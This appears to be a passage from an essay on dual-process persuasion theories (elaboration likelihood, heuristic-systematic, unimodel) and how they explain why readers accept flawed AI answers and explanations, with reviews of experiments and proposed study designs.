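Chaiken and Maheswaran (1994), in *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing*, varied the quality of the arguments instead. People read a favourable description of the XT-100, a new telephone answering machine, under conditions that differed in three ways:

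- **Importance.** Some people learned that they belonged to a small group whose answers would carry a lot of weight, and that the machine would be on sale in their area. The others learned that they belonged to a large group, that individual opinions didn't matter and that the machine would be on sale elsewhere.
- **Source.** The description supposedly came from *Consumer Reports*, a magazine that tests products, or from a promotional pamphlet by the discount store Kmart.
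- **Arguments.** These were strong, weak or an ambiguous mixture of the two.

People then gave their opinion of the machine and listed their thoughts about the description. To measure systematic processing, the researchers subtracted the number of negative thoughts each person had about the machine's features from the number of positive ones.

| | *Consumer Reports* | Kmart pamphlet |
|---|---|---|
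| **Low importance, any arguments** | The source alone raises opinions | The source alone lowers opinions |
| **High importance, strong arguments** | Source and arguments both raise opinions (additivity) | The arguments decide, despite the source (attenuation) |
| **High importance, mixed arguments** | The source makes thoughts about the machine more favourable (bias) and also raises opinions directly | The source makes thoughts about the machine less favourable (bias) and also lowers opinions directly |
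| **High importance, weak arguments** | The arguments decide, despite the source (attenuation) | Source and arguments both lower opinions (additivity) |

When the task was unimportant, the source affected people's opinions but not their thoughts about the machine. People seem to have inferred directly that a credible source was right.

When the task was important, the outcome depended on how the source and the arguments combined. In *additivity*, a cue and the arguments support the same conclusion, and each influences the reader separately. In *attenuation*, a careful reader finds reasons that contradict the cue, and the cue loses its influence. In *bias*, the cue changes how the reader judges the arguments.

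The evidence for additivity is the weakest. In the two cells where it appeared, the better source always came with the better arguments, so only the thought lists could separate their effects. If the lists missed some of what people thought about the arguments, the effect of those missed thoughts would look like a separate effect of the source. The bias result is more secure, because people who received the mixed arguments differed only in the source they were given, and this changed what they thought about the machine. But they listed their thoughts after stating their opinions, so some of the thoughts may have been justifications.

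Bias is the most worrying possibility for AI explanations, because reading carefully doesn't protect against it. In the disease test, the missing 1% gave Tomas a reason to doubt the answer, and his trust in the AI resolved that doubt. Priya saw no flaw, so any trust she had in the AI would only have added to the arguments' effect. If the AI had claimed that 9% of 990 is 9, both would probably have caught the mistake whatever they thought of the AI. Trust should therefore bias careful readers most when a flaw leaves them unsure whether the answer is right. But an answering machine has no single correct evaluation, so the experiment can't establish how strongly trust would bias someone checking a calculation.

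Darke and colleagues found in 1998 that a cue can direct people's thinking even when they have no arguments to interpret. Chaiken and Ledgerwood report that the researchers told students a poll had found that 80% of their fellow students supported, or opposed, a comprehensive exam. Students whom the exam could affect had thoughts that leaned the same way as the poll, and these thoughts influenced their attitudes. They were also more persuaded by a poll of 1,000 students than by a poll of ten, while students whom the exam couldn't affect were persuaded equally by both. The involved students were evidently thinking about how good the cue was as well as about the exam.

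Arguments can also change what people think of the source, as they did in the 1981 exam experiment. Reimer, Mata and colleagues (2005) argue in *On the Interplay between Heuristic and Systematic Processes in Persuasion* that the involved students may therefore have used the rule about experts after all. The students could have inferred from good arguments that the author was an expert, and then trusted the expert.

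To test this, the researchers gave 100 psychology students in Basel an article proposing a change to their degree. Better arguments increased both agreement and the author's perceived expertise. Controlling for perceived expertise reduced the standardized effect of the arguments on agreement from 0.54 to 0.38. *The Use of Heuristics in Persuasion* (Reimer, Mata and Stoecklin, 2004) reports the same partial reduction among 97 students. But in both experiments, describing the author as a more advanced psychology student also raised his perceived expertise without measurably increasing agreement. Students may have thought better of the author because they liked his proposal. The description changed perceived expertise less than the arguments did, so the experiments could also have missed a small effect on agreement.

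### Where the two models differ

Kruglanski and Thompson point out that the elaboration likelihood model allows both of its routes to operate at once. Chaiken and Ledgerwood therefore overstate its difference from the heuristic-systematic model when they write that it treats the routes as mutually exclusive.

The main disagreement is over what happens as motivation rises. In Petty and Cacioppo's model, people who think more about the arguments give less weight to cues, but in Chaiken's they need not. She and her colleagues argued in 1989 that caring about a topic can bring heuristics to mind more easily and make people more alert to cues. Sorrentino and colleagues had already found one such case, in which people with a strong preference for certainty were *more* influenced by an expert source when the topic mattered to them. This finding favours Chaiken's model, but not decisively, because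 Petty and Cacioppo can reply that the source served as an argument or biased people's thoughts.

Most of the early experiments showed attenuation, which both models predict. Chaiken and her colleagues replied that the usual design tests additivity poorly. It combines two sources with two levels of argument quality, so the source and the arguments contradict each other in half of the groups. Chaiken's team recommended adding groups that received no cue, which would make an additive effect easier to detect in the groups where the source and the arguments agree.

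Heuristic processing is also narrower than the peripheral route, because it always involves a rule. The peripheral route covers any attitude change that doesn't depend on thinking about the arguments. This includes using learned rules, liking something because it is familiar or has repeatedly appeared alongside something pleasant, and even reasoning elaborately about something other than the arguments. Chaiken's model is more specific about when thinking stops, because it proposes that readers stop once they reach a target level of confidence. Petty and Cacioppo list conditions that make thinking more or less likely, but set no such target.

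The two models differ on bias mostly in emphasis. Petty and Cacioppo's biased processing and Chaiken's bias hypothesis both describe what Tomas does. Both models also allow for motives other than wanting to be right, although Chaiken explicitly names two: defending a view one already holds and making a good impression on others.

For AI, the trade-off matters most in practice. If it always held, getting users to care more about an answer would reliably reduce the influence of the AI's reputation. But if Chaiken is right, users who care more may read more closely and still be swayed by it, either directly or through how they interpret what they read.

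### The case for a single route

Kruglanski and Thompson call their alternative the *unimodel*. Their argument has four premises:

1. People form opinions by drawing conclusions from evidence. A piece of information is evidence for someone if they already hold an if-then belief that connects it to the conclusion.
2. Arguments and cues both fit this description. Suppose Dr Smith, an environmental expert, says that freon destroys the ozone layer and that governments should ban it. One listener believes that if something destroys the ozone layer, governments should ban it. Another believes that if an expert holds an opinion, it is correct. Each combines a general belief with a fact, and both conclude that freon should go.
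3. Cues are not inherently shorter, simpler, earlier or less relevant than arguments. To a devout person, the authority of scripture may be more relevant than a flawless secular argument. In court, lawyers may argue at length over an expert witness's credentials before the witness makes two short points.
4. Motivation and ability matter because some evidence is hard to extract. They should therefore affect a long, complicated cue in the same way as a long, complicated argument.

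They compare cues and arguments to two forms of the painkiller Tylenol, caplets and tablets. One caplet may contain a bigger dose than one tablet, but if the doses are equal, the form makes no difference.

In many experiments, motivation affected cues and arguments in opposite ways, which is an obvious difficulty for the single-route account. Kruglanski and Thompson reply that those experiments confounded the type of information with how hard it was to process. They examined 13 prominent experiments, six on the elaboration likelihood model and seven on Chaiken's, and judged the cue easier to process in every one. The cue also came before the arguments in ten of them. In the exam experiment, for example, students learned in a sentence or so who had written the proposal and then heard eight arguments. Students with no stake in the exam may have relied on the source because that information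 was brief and came first, and they might have relied equally on a brief opening argument.

The confound is real, but not quite as uniform as they suggest. By their own account, the cue and the arguments were about the same length in two of the 13, including Chaiken's 1980 experiments. In those cases the explanation has to rest on the order or difficulty of the information, not its length.

### Long cues and short arguments

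Kruglanski and Thompson tested their account by making the source cue long. Students read a one-page résumé of an educator, followed by his letter supporting a comprehensive exam. The résumé presented him as an expert either on university curricula or on physical education for schoolchildren. Students whom the exam could affect agreed more with the curriculum expert than with the physical education expert (0.22 against −0.95 on a scale from −4 to 4). For other students, his expertise made no reliable difference. This is the reverse of the 1981 result, in which the source mattered mainly to uninvolved students.

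In a second experiment, everyone had a stake in the exam, but half had to keep a nine-digit number in mind while reading. Expertise increased agreement only among those without this distraction. A third experiment repeated the design and added a version in which a summary of about 50 words replaced the résumé. This is the best test of the three because it varied the length of the cue within one experiment. The table gives average agreement with the exam.

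| | Curriculum expert | Physical education expert |
|---|---|---|
| **Short summary, no distraction** | 0.57 | −0.52 |
| **Short summary, distraction** | 1.08 | −0.78 |
| **Long résumé, no distraction** | 0.81 | −1.05 |
| **Long résumé, distraction** | −0.43 | 0.65 |

Distraction didn't weaken the effect of the short summary, but it eliminated the advantage the long résumé gave the curriculum expert. The interaction between expertise, distraction and length was significant (p < .02). In the bottom row, however, the physical education expert did better by about one point. The two educators should have done about equally well if distracted students had simply failed to take in the résumé, and the reversal has no obvious explanation under the unimodel. With roughly 16 students in each group, it may be noise, but it also makes up part of the interaction.

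In the fourth experiment, 174 students read two one-sentence arguments followed by six longer ones, with no source cue. The researchers varied the strength of each set separately. Among students with no stake in the exam, strengthening the short arguments raised agreement from 0.93 to 2.20, while strengthening the long ones barely affected it. Among students with a stake, strengthening the long arguments raised agreement from 0.33 to 1.94, while strengthening the short ones made little difference. The short opening arguments therefore affected agreement in the same way that cues had in earlier research.

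### Replies from the two-process side

Supporters of either dual-process model can explain the résumé results as biased reading. The letter mixed weak and strong arguments, and in the answering machine experiment, the source biased how careful readers judged that kind of message. Involved students may have judged the letter's arguments more favourably because they came from an expert.

Kruglanski and Thompson anticipated this and examined the thoughts students had listed. Thoughts about the exam in general, together with new arguments the students came up with themselves, accounted for the effect of the long résumé, while thoughts about the arguments in the letter didn't. They conclude that the effect didn't come from central or systematic processing, because researchers on both models measure such processing by thoughts about the arguments presented.

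That is a fair account of the answering machine experiment, which counted only thoughts about the features described. It fits Petty and Cacioppo less well, because elaboration in their model includes relating a message to one's own knowledge. The coding instruction that Kruglanski and Thompson quote from Petty's group is to discard thoughts irrelevant to the topic, and a student's own argument for or against the exam is relevant. By that standard, the expert's résumé could well have biased central processing. When the summary was short, thoughts about the letter's arguments did account for the effect of expertise, as the bias explanation predicts.

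Bias doesn't explain why the résumé failed to influence uninvolved students, who should have relied on the source most. The natural answer is that they didn't bother to absorb a page of credentials. If so, using a cue can take motivation, which is Kruglanski and Thompson's main point.

Petty and Cacioppo can explain the fourth experiment more easily, since their model allows good arguments to have some influence on careless readers. They also have explanations for why cues matter less to careful readers, for instance that the arguments drown out the cues. Kruglanski and Thompson accept these explanations but note that a long set of arguments could drown out a brief argument in the same way.

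Chaiken's side can answer differently. Chaiken and Ledgerwood define systematic processing to include thinking carefully about the person arguing as well as about the arguments, so someone who studies a résumé closely is processing it systematically, and the results are consistent with the model. Darke's finding that involved students cared about the size of a poll fits this definition too. But anyone who defends the model this way is separating the two modes by how people process information and no longer by the type of information, which concedes most of what Kruglanski and Thompson wanted.

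The remaining question is whether applying one ready-made rule is a different kind of processing from working through several considerations, or just less of it. The experiments so far can't settle this, because on either view people need more motivation to use evidence that is harder to process.

The field's history offers a broader argument for keeping more than one process. *Persuasion*, a short history in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, describes how researchers once assumed that each variable, such as emotion or credibility, worked through only one process. Contradictory findings accumulated until theories with several processes brought some order. The unimodel avoids the old assumption because it allows the same information to support different conclusions, depending on what people already believe. Persuasion that involves no inference, such as coming to like something through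 repetition, is a more serious problem for it. Kruglanski and Thompson doubt that this requires a separate system of reasoning, but they accept that it might limit how widely their model applies.

### What the objection changes for AI explanations

If Kruglanski and Thompson are right, it still matters how much a reader thinks about an AI's answer, but thinking about the reasons and thinking about the AI involve the same process. Ruth's mistake in the disease test is then that she settled for so little evidence, and it is incidental that her evidence concerned the AI's record. Another reader might look up how the AI performs on probability problems, check who tested it and find that it often neglects base rates. That reader would rely entirely on information about the source, and would be better protected than Priya, who examined only the reasons.

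Reasons can also persuade people who have barely thought about them. If the AI had written only "90%, because the test detects 90% of cases", a hurried reader might accept the answer because of that one clause, much as the uninvolved students accepted the brief opening arguments. So an explanation can increase acceptance without making anyone read carefully.

The objection also changes who we should expect to be hard to correct. Kruglanski and Thompson expect attitudes to last and resist counterarguments when people have processed the evidence deeply, whatever kind of evidence it was. Someone who accepted the 90% after studying the AI's credentials at length might defend it as stubbornly as Priya.

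Finally, many obvious experiments on AI would repeat the old confound between the kind of information and its length. Suppose researchers show people a one-line statement of an AI's accuracy and a 200-word explanation of its answer, and find that busy people respond to the accuracy statement and attentive people to the explanation. Either the kind of information or its length could have caused the difference. To separate the two, the researchers would also need to test a long account of the AI's record and a one-line explanation.

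## How to tell which route led a reader to accept an AI answer

Researchers applied the elaboration likelihood model to computer advice long before chatbots. In the 1990s, this advice came from expert systems, which used if-then rules to work through specialist problems. Lyytinen, Schmitt and Mak used the model in *User participation in knowledge update of expert systems* to study how taking part in a system's design affects people's acceptance of its recommendations. In *Persuasiveness of expert systems*, Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga (1998) found that their 84 participants considered an expert system more objective and rational than a human adviser who gave the same arguments.

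Dijkstra (1999), in *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice*, asked why people accept a system's wrong answers. Of his 71 participants, 36 agreed with the system every time it was wrong. They reported less mental effort than the other 35, remembered less and found the cases easier. Dijkstra concluded that they had hardly studied the advice and just trusted the system.

He may be right, but the participants' own decisions determined which group they were in. Disagreeing takes effort, because a reader who rejects an answer has to work out what is wrong with it. Priya, who read every step of the disease test and found no fault, would also have called it an easy case. A feeling of ease may also come from how the advice is presented. In the 1998 experiment, people found a problem easier when the advice supposedly came from an expert system and appeared as if-then rules.

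### The models reach AI explanations

Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, connected the elaboration likelihood model to research on explaining AI. They had built a program that rated how positive or negative a piece of writing was, and one version coloured each word by the emotion the program associated with it. The colours described the program's calculation but gave no reasons why its rating was correct. Drawing on earlier work, they suggested that people stay on the peripheral route while a system does what they expect, and think harder when it surprises them.

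A companion paper, *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (2018), found that the colours helped people who thought the program was behaving oddly, but could undermine the confidence of people who thought it was working well. The researchers used the persuasion model as a parallel and didn't test which route anyone had taken. Their suggestion resembles Maheswaran and Chaiken's finding that casual readers look closely when the content contradicts a cue. It implies that readers may not look closely at a wrong answer that matches their own guess, because someone who had also guessed 90% would not be surprised by the AI's 90%.

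*Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) combines both dual-process models, the unimodel and several other theories into the Knowledge-based Persuasion Model. It covers chatbots, avatars and robots that generate their own behaviour. In this model, an agent's knowledge of itself, the user and the situation shapes how it tries to persuade, which in turn shapes how the user responds.

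In a first test, 113 people discussed fitness, nutrition and investment decisions with a chatbot based on GPT-4, which is now several generations old. The chatbot was more persuasive when it had information about the user or the decision. This worked mainly by improving people's attitudes to the chatbot, which in turn improved their attitudes to its message. That order is consistent with people judging the arguments more kindly because they liked the source. But the extra information also changed the arguments, and the test didn't measure how much anyone thought about them. It also left out the theoretical model's middle step, the agent's persuasive behaviour, because researchers lack a reliable way to measure it.

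Springer and Whittaker list the number and length of arguments among peripheral cues, while Vonschallen and colleagues group them with argument quality as characteristics of the message. Either classification can be right, because a variable can play several roles in persuasion.

### What a longer explanation can do

Lengthening the AI's explanation in the disease test from three steps to twelve could affect a reader in at least four ways, each of which would produce a different result in an experiment.

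| Role of the extra length | What happens to the reader | What an experiment would find |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | Assumes that a long answer is a careful one | Padding works as well as new reasons |
| Added evidence | Finds further reasons to agree | New reasons raise acceptance, but padding doesn't |
| Bias | Expects a thorough answer, so gives a doubtful step the benefit of the doubt | Length raises acceptance mostly when the flaw is debatable |
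| Deterrent | Gives up reading and falls back on who is speaking | The quality of the reasons matters less, and the source matters more |

The roles can also cancel out. If length impresses some readers and puts off others, average acceptance may not change at all.

Emotional language can also be part of the substance for someone who is thinking hard and a cue for someone who isn't, as Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*. A logical error can be a cue too. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants described using fallacies in the AI's explanations to judge how trustworthy its decision was. A person who does this has read closely enough to spot a fallacy, but may then use it to judge the system instead of considering whether the claim is true.

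### The test as a regression

Labelling a feature a cue or an argument in advance therefore doesn't reveal the route. What can reveal it is how acceptance changes when researchers vary the reasons and the source separately, among people who are thinking more and people who are thinking less. The 1981 exam experiment followed this plan, and a regression expresses it compactly:

acceptance = b₀ + b₁Q + b₂S + b₃E + b₄(Q × E) + b₅(S × E)

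Q is argument quality, S is source credibility, and E is elaboration, or how much people think about the message. The effect of argument quality is b₁ + b₄E, so b₄ measures how much that effect grows with elaboration. The effect of source credibility is likewise b₂ + b₅E.

The elaboration likelihood model predicts a positive b₄ and a negative b₅, because people who think more about a message are influenced more by its arguments and less by cues. In the exam experiment, if E is 0 for students whose exam was ten years away and 1 for those facing it the next year, the coefficients are roughly 0.3 for b₁, 0.7 for b₂, 0.8 for b₄ and −0.6 for b₅.

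Chaiken's model also implies a positive b₄, but b₅ can be close to zero if careful readers use the source as well as the arguments. In Kruglanski and Thompson's single-route account, the sign of b₅ depends on how hard the source information is to process. It could be positive if the source is described in a one-page résumé, which only motivated readers would take in. A negative b₅ therefore supports the trade-off between arguments and cues only if the experiment made both about equally easy to process.

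Three problems arise when the outcome is acceptance of an AI's answer.

Good reasons usually accompany right answers, so a reader who ignores the explanation and works out the answer alone will still accept more of the well-argued answers, and will look like someone who weighed the reasons. Using only wrong answers removes this problem, but then the study can't measure how well readers tell right answers from wrong ones.

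Second, acceptance can't exceed 100%. Suppose a credible source raises acceptance from 50% to 70% among hurried readers and from 90% to 96% among careful ones. Its effect shrinks from 20 percentage points to 6, so b₅ is negative. But many analyses of yes-or-no choices use odds, and the source multiplies the odds of acceptance by about 2.3 for hurried readers and 2.7 for careful ones, which makes b₅ positive. An interaction that depends on the scale is weak evidence about which route readers took. The safest remedy is to choose answers that readers accept about half the time.

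Finally, E is elaboration, which researchers can't set directly. They can change how much depends on the answer, or how much time people have, and then check whether this changed how much people thought about the answer. If they instead compare people who chose to read for longer with people who didn't, the groups may also differ in other ways, such as knowledge or trust in AI.

### Three kinds of reader with the same average

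An invented experiment shows how much the overall acceptance rate can hide. Every reader sees the disease test problem with the wrong answer, 90%, supported by one of two versions of the reasons. The subtle version gives the original three steps, which don't use the fact that only 1% of people are sick. In the blatant version, the AI claims that false alarms are rarer than the disease because 9% is less than 1%. Half the readers of each version learn that the answer comes from a hospital-tested AI medical assistant (the credible source), and the other half that it comes from an unnamed chatbot (the plain source).

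Cue readers respond only to the source, and argument readers only to the reasons. Biased readers also examine the reasons, but trust in the source influences their judgement when a flaw is hard to identify. The table shows the percentage of each group that accepts the answer.

| | Blatant flaw, credible source | Blatant flaw, plain source | Subtle flaw, credible source | Subtle flaw, plain source | Average |
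|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cue readers** | 70 | 40 | 70 | 40 | 55 |
| **Argument readers** | 30 | 30 | 80 | 80 | 55 |
| **Biased readers** | 30 | 30 | 90 | 70 | 55 |

All three groups accept the wrong answer 55% of the time overall, so reporting only overreliance would hide the differences between them. For cue readers, the source raises acceptance by 30 percentage points whether the flaw is blatant or subtle. For argument readers, the source makes no difference, but acceptance is 50 points higher when the flaw is subtle. (In the pretest sense of argument quality, the subtle version is the stronger argument because it leaves careful readers with more favourable thoughts.) For biased readers, the source adds nothing when the flaw is blatant and 20 points when it is subtle.

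In the biased pattern, the effect of the source depends on the reasons, and the regression above has no term for this interaction. Researchers who want to detect people like Tomas have to add a Q × S term, and preferably its interaction with elaboration. Without these terms, the regression would show an average source effect of 10 points for biased readers, but not that the effect comes entirely from the subtle flaw.

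A credible source can also discourage people from reading the reasons. Suppose it leads half of the argument readers to skip them and accept the answer 70% of the time, as cue readers do. Acceptance then rises from 30% to 50% for the blatant flaw and falls from 80% to 75% for the subtle one. Trust can therefore cause both bias, which raises acceptance of the subtle flaw, and reduced reading, which raises acceptance of the blatant one. Asking people to read more carefully would help only with reduced reading, so bias needs a different remedy.

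Even averages from all four cells can hide differences between people. In a group that is half cue readers and half argument readers, a credible source adds 15 points to acceptance and a subtle flaw adds 25, with no interaction. A group in which everyone gives some weight to both, which is what Chaiken means by additivity, would produce the same figures. To tell the two groups apart, researchers need each person to judge many answers, so they can estimate how much that person responds to flaws and to sources.

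### When nobody can see the flaw

The test works only if a thinking reader could notice the difference between the two versions. If both flaws were as hard to see as the missing 1%, argument readers would accept both versions 80% of the time. Like cue readers, they would then be unaffected by the change of flaw.

In the full design, varying the source would still distinguish the two groups. But many AI experiments use a single system with a single description, so they can vary only the flaw. With the credible source alone, cue readers would accept 70% of both the flawed and sound versions, and argument readers would accept 80% of both. The flaw would have no effect in either group, and a researcher who concluded from this that people hadn't read the reasons would be wrong about all the argument readers.

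In the Nijmegen experiment on oral exams, students almost never mentioned the planted flaws. A researcher looking only at their attitudes could not have told whether they had ignored the evidence or had considered it and missed the flaws.

Researchers can check whether a flaw is detectable by first asking similar people to search for it, with plenty of time and a reward for finding it. If hardly anyone succeeds, researchers can't use that flaw to tell who was thinking. They can also use several flaws that range from obvious to obscure. In a maze experiment, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) varied how easy the AI's mistake was to see, for instance by highlighting the point where its path went over a wall. The more visible the explanation made the mistake, the less people overrelied on the AI. A 2026 review of automation bias concluded that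 explanations often fail to improve accuracy. This is compatible with the maze result if ordinary explanations seldom make an AI's mistakes so easy to see.

### Thoughts, reading time and effort

Varying both the flaws in an answer and its source requires many participants and several versions of every answer. Researchers have also tried many signs that might show more directly how much someone thought.

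Asking people to list their thoughts is the most informative of these methods, because it can show what they thought about. Priya might write that the detection rate is high and false alarms are uncommon, while Tomas might write that he wondered about the 1% and decided the AI had allowed for it. No measure of time or effort would reveal this difference. But people usually list their thoughts after deciding, so they may supply reasons they didn't have at the time. Asking before the decision avoids this but may make people think more than they otherwise would, so a comparison group should decide without listing any thoughts. Readers who have seen an AI's explanation can also simply repeat its steps, so comments that go beyond the text, such as an objection or a check against the original figures, are better evidence of elaboration than a long list of thoughts.

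Reading time is easier to collect but harder to interpret. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked people's eyes while they considered an AI's suggestions for a shift plan. When the suggestions came with explanations, people looked more at the explanation area and less at the plan. Both shifts were large (rank correlations of 0.68 and −0.78, on a scale from −1 to 1), but explanations did not significantly change how many suggestions people accepted or how confident they were. The paper inferred "a shallow, heuristic mode of engagement", in which the explanation reassured people even though they didn't evaluate it.

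The explanations may merely have reassured people. But people may also have read them carefully and found that they supported suggestions they would have accepted anyway. Or the explanations might have led people to accept some suggestions and reject others, leaving the total number accepted unchanged. To establish that the explanations merely reassured people, the researchers would need to vary their quality and find that poor ones worked as well as good ones. The drop in attention to the plan is perhaps more worrying, because people could have used the plan to check the advice for themselves.

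Very short reading times are more useful than long ones for telling which route a reader took. A reader who accepts a 200-word explanation after two seconds hasn't weighed it, but one who takes two minutes may have been thinking about it, struggling with the language or answering a text message.

Self-rated mental effort, which Dijkstra's participants reported, has the same ambiguity, because people can work hard on something other than the arguments. Imposing a mental load is more informative, for instance by having people remember a nine-digit number while they read. If argument readers accept the blatant flaw 30% of the time without the load and 60% with it, they must have been using some capacity to reject it. The load should have much less effect on cue readers who know only that a hospital tested the system. But a load also erased the curriculum expert's advantage when Kruglanski and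 Thompson described him in a long résumé. Sensitivity to load therefore indicates that someone was doing demanding work, but researchers can conclude that the work concerned the arguments only if the information about the source was short.

### Memory, persistence and self-report

Recall can show that someone took in the explanation. Leo couldn't have repeated the three steps a minute later, so he can't have given them much thought. The reverse inference is weaker. In the exam experiment, students with a stake remembered no more arguments than the others, although the arguments influenced them far more. One reason is that people who judge an argument as they read it can keep the conclusion and forget the details. Recall is more closely linked to opinion in people who form a judgement later, because they depend on what they remember. Most chatbot users decide as they read, so recall is a poor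 guide to their thinking.

Petty and Cacioppo claim in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* that attitudes formed by thinking about arguments last longer, so another option is to ask people after a week or two whether they still believe the answer. Persistence also matters in itself, because a mistake that lasts can do more harm. But it is only indirect evidence of the route, because repetition can also make an attitude based on cues last. Factual answers add another difficulty, because someone can remember "90%" for years without remembering any reason for it. Giving people the correct calculation later and checking whether they defend the AI's reasoning against it would reveal more.

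Carrillo and colleagues had 770 Italian adults discuss climate change, health misinformation or maths anxiety with a language model once a week for four weeks. After each conversation, people rated how strongly they held their initial view and how much the conversation had changed their opinion. Strong convictions mostly stayed strong, while reports of changed opinions varied much more. People can evidently feel that a conversation influenced them and still be as sure of their original position as before. Measuring persuasion only by reported opinion change would therefore have shown more of it than measuring it by strength of conviction.

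People can't always report how they decided, because they can apply a rule such as "long answers are careful answers" without noticing. Their reports can still be informative when they are unflattering, as when someone admits to skipping the explanation. A claim to have used the explanation is harder to interpret. In *Show me the evidence*, people who trusted the AI more agreed with it more often (a correlation of about 0.43) and also reported using its explanations somewhat more (0.26). They may have weighed the explanations as evidence and come to trust the AI because the explanations were good, or they may have relied on the explanations mostly because they already trusted the AI.

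In the nurse-scheduling experiment, too, four participants said that explanations increased their trust or made them more willing to act on the AI's advice, but neither acceptance nor questionnaire scores for trust rose significantly.

These measures are most useful in combination with the full design. If a credible source makes people more likely to accept flawed answers only when the flaws are subtle, and people mention the flaw in their listed thoughts but then excuse it, the two findings together are strong evidence of biased reading. Either finding alone would be weaker evidence.

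### Inferring the route from the situation or the text

Researchers sometimes infer the route without measuring the reader's thinking. *The Impact of AI Generated Content on Decision Making* (2026), for example, interprets its results through the elaboration likelihood model and links central-route processing to topics that people find relevant, familiar and within their expertise. These conditions make elaboration more likely, but a person who knows a topic well may recognise the question and answer it from memory, without reading the AI's reasons.

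Another shortcut is to infer the route from the message. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) examined how often language models use persuasive techniques without being asked to. They took questions from four Reddit forums and generated 6,000 conversations with five models, some with instructions to persuade and some without. Language models also wrote the users' messages, in 15 styles ranging from argumentative to emotional. Another model labelled the techniques in each reply.

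Of 7,657 replies from language models that were not instructed to persuade, 7,654 contained at least one persuasion technique. Logical appeals appeared in 68.9% of the replies, compared with 22.6% of 372 human comments on the same Reddit posts, which relied more on negative emotion and personal testimony. Poungpeth and colleagues conclude that persuasion by language models works mainly through the central route, while human persuasion leans towards the peripheral route.

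The counts are good evidence about what chatbots write, although Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did the labelling, was also one of the five models studied. They can't support the conclusion about routes, because a route is how a reader processes a message, and the audit didn't measure that or whether the replies persuaded readers. The three steps in the disease test would presumably count as a logical appeal despite their bad logic. Priya takes the central route through them, while Leo takes the peripheral route because their orderly appearance impresses him. If readers have learned that evidence and numbered reasoning are signs of competence, a style full of logical appeals may even produce a lot of peripheral persuasion.

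In the audit, encouragement appeared in 53.1% of replies in mental-health conversations, compared with 19.6% overall. Classifying by technique would therefore place more of the persuasion in those conversations on the peripheral route, but someone in distress may think very hard about whether the encouragement is justified. Poungpeth and colleagues caution that finding a technique in a message doesn't establish that the message persuades anyone. It also doesn't establish which route the persuasion would take.

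### Inferring the route from comments

*Analyzing the persuasion mechanism of AI-generated rumors via the elaboration likelihood model* (2025) uses 11,942 comments that people posted on Chinese video platforms and news sites about AI-generated rumours, such as a video of the Hanging Monastery collapsing. Two coders assigned each comment to a route. Comments that gave reasons or evidence, questioned the source or discussed wider issues counted as central. Emotional outbursts, appeals to authority or the majority, personal attacks and simple agreement counted as peripheral. The coders classed 90.5% of the comments as peripheral, and three quarters of those were emotional.

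The coders agreed closely (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement). This shows that they applied the scheme consistently, but it doesn't show that the scheme detects routes. Many of the comments coded as peripheral demand punishment for whoever spread the fake, such as "Strictly investigate and punish this type of garbage!!!!" Its writer evidently didn't believe the rumour, so it makes little sense to say that the rumour persuaded them by the peripheral route. They may have examined the video closely, concluded that it was fake, and posted only their anger.

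Two of the published examples show how much the classification depends on what people choose to write down. "Scared me to death, AI fakes are terrifying" is classed as a peripheral comment. The same words are classed as central when the writer first mentions having been at the monastery that morning. The second writer had good evidence against the rumour, but the first may have had some too and left it out. The scheme also applies the central label loosely. About 30% of the central comments question the source or its motives. Chaiken and Ledgerwood could accept this as systematic processing if the writer had thought carefully, but it involves little thought about the content of the rumour.

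The researcher attributes the 90.5% to the realism of AI-generated content, which supposedly leaves people less able and less motivated to think. But the study didn't include comments on ordinary rumours for comparison, so the figure might be just as high without AI. It might also reflect who comments, since angry or frightened people are more likely to post. The researcher acknowledges this last problem and that comments don't directly measure psychological processes.

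To support a claim about persuasion, the study would need to ask people what they believed before and after seeing a rumour, and to give some versions of the rumour an inconsistency that an attentive viewer could catch. If people believed the inconsistent version as readily as the consistent one, and a trusted account's name made both more believable, that would be good evidence of the peripheral route, whether their comments were calm or angry.

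## Acceptance from source and style

In the disease test, Ruth accepted the wrong answer because the AI had worked well for her before, and Leo accepted it because it looked like careful work. Neither weighed the three steps. If most people who accept wrong AI answers are like Ruth and Leo, the quality of an AI's reasoning should have little effect on whether people agree with it.

Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, apply both dual-process models to AI systems and suggest which simple rules such readers might be using. Two of these rules matter most here:

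- The *machine heuristic* is the belief that machines are more reliable than humans. Someone who holds it would trust an AI's 90% over a nurse's estimate even on first use. Ruth's own rule is narrower, because she trusts this particular AI on its record.
- The *explainability heuristic* treats having an explanation as a sign of competence, whatever the explanation contains. Leo comes close to this when he takes the numbered steps as proof that something has worked the problem out.

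Liao and Sundar use the explainability heuristic to account for earlier experiments in which explanations led people to trust AI too much. Those results don't establish the heuristic by themselves, because people may have read the explanations and found them convincing. A sharper test is to give people an explanation with no content, which should work about as well as a real one if they are relying on the heuristic.

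### Reasons with nothing in them

Psychologists tested whether empty reasons persuade people long before anyone tested this with AI. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978), Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz describe an experimenter who asked people at a photocopier to let them go first. The experimenter gave some people no reason, some a real reason (being in a rush) and some an empty one (having to make copies). When the favour was small, 60% agreed without a reason, 94% with the real reason and 93% with the empty one.

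The empty reason helped only when the favour was small, although people often cite this result as proof that any "because" will do. When the favour was larger, only 24% agreed when given the empty reason, the same as with no reason, while 42% agreed when given the real one. People evidently noticed that the reason was empty once agreeing was more of an inconvenience. Valerie Folkes argued in 1985 that they had been listening even when the favour was small. In her partial replication, people agreed more readily when the reason was outside the requester's control, so they must have taken in what it was.

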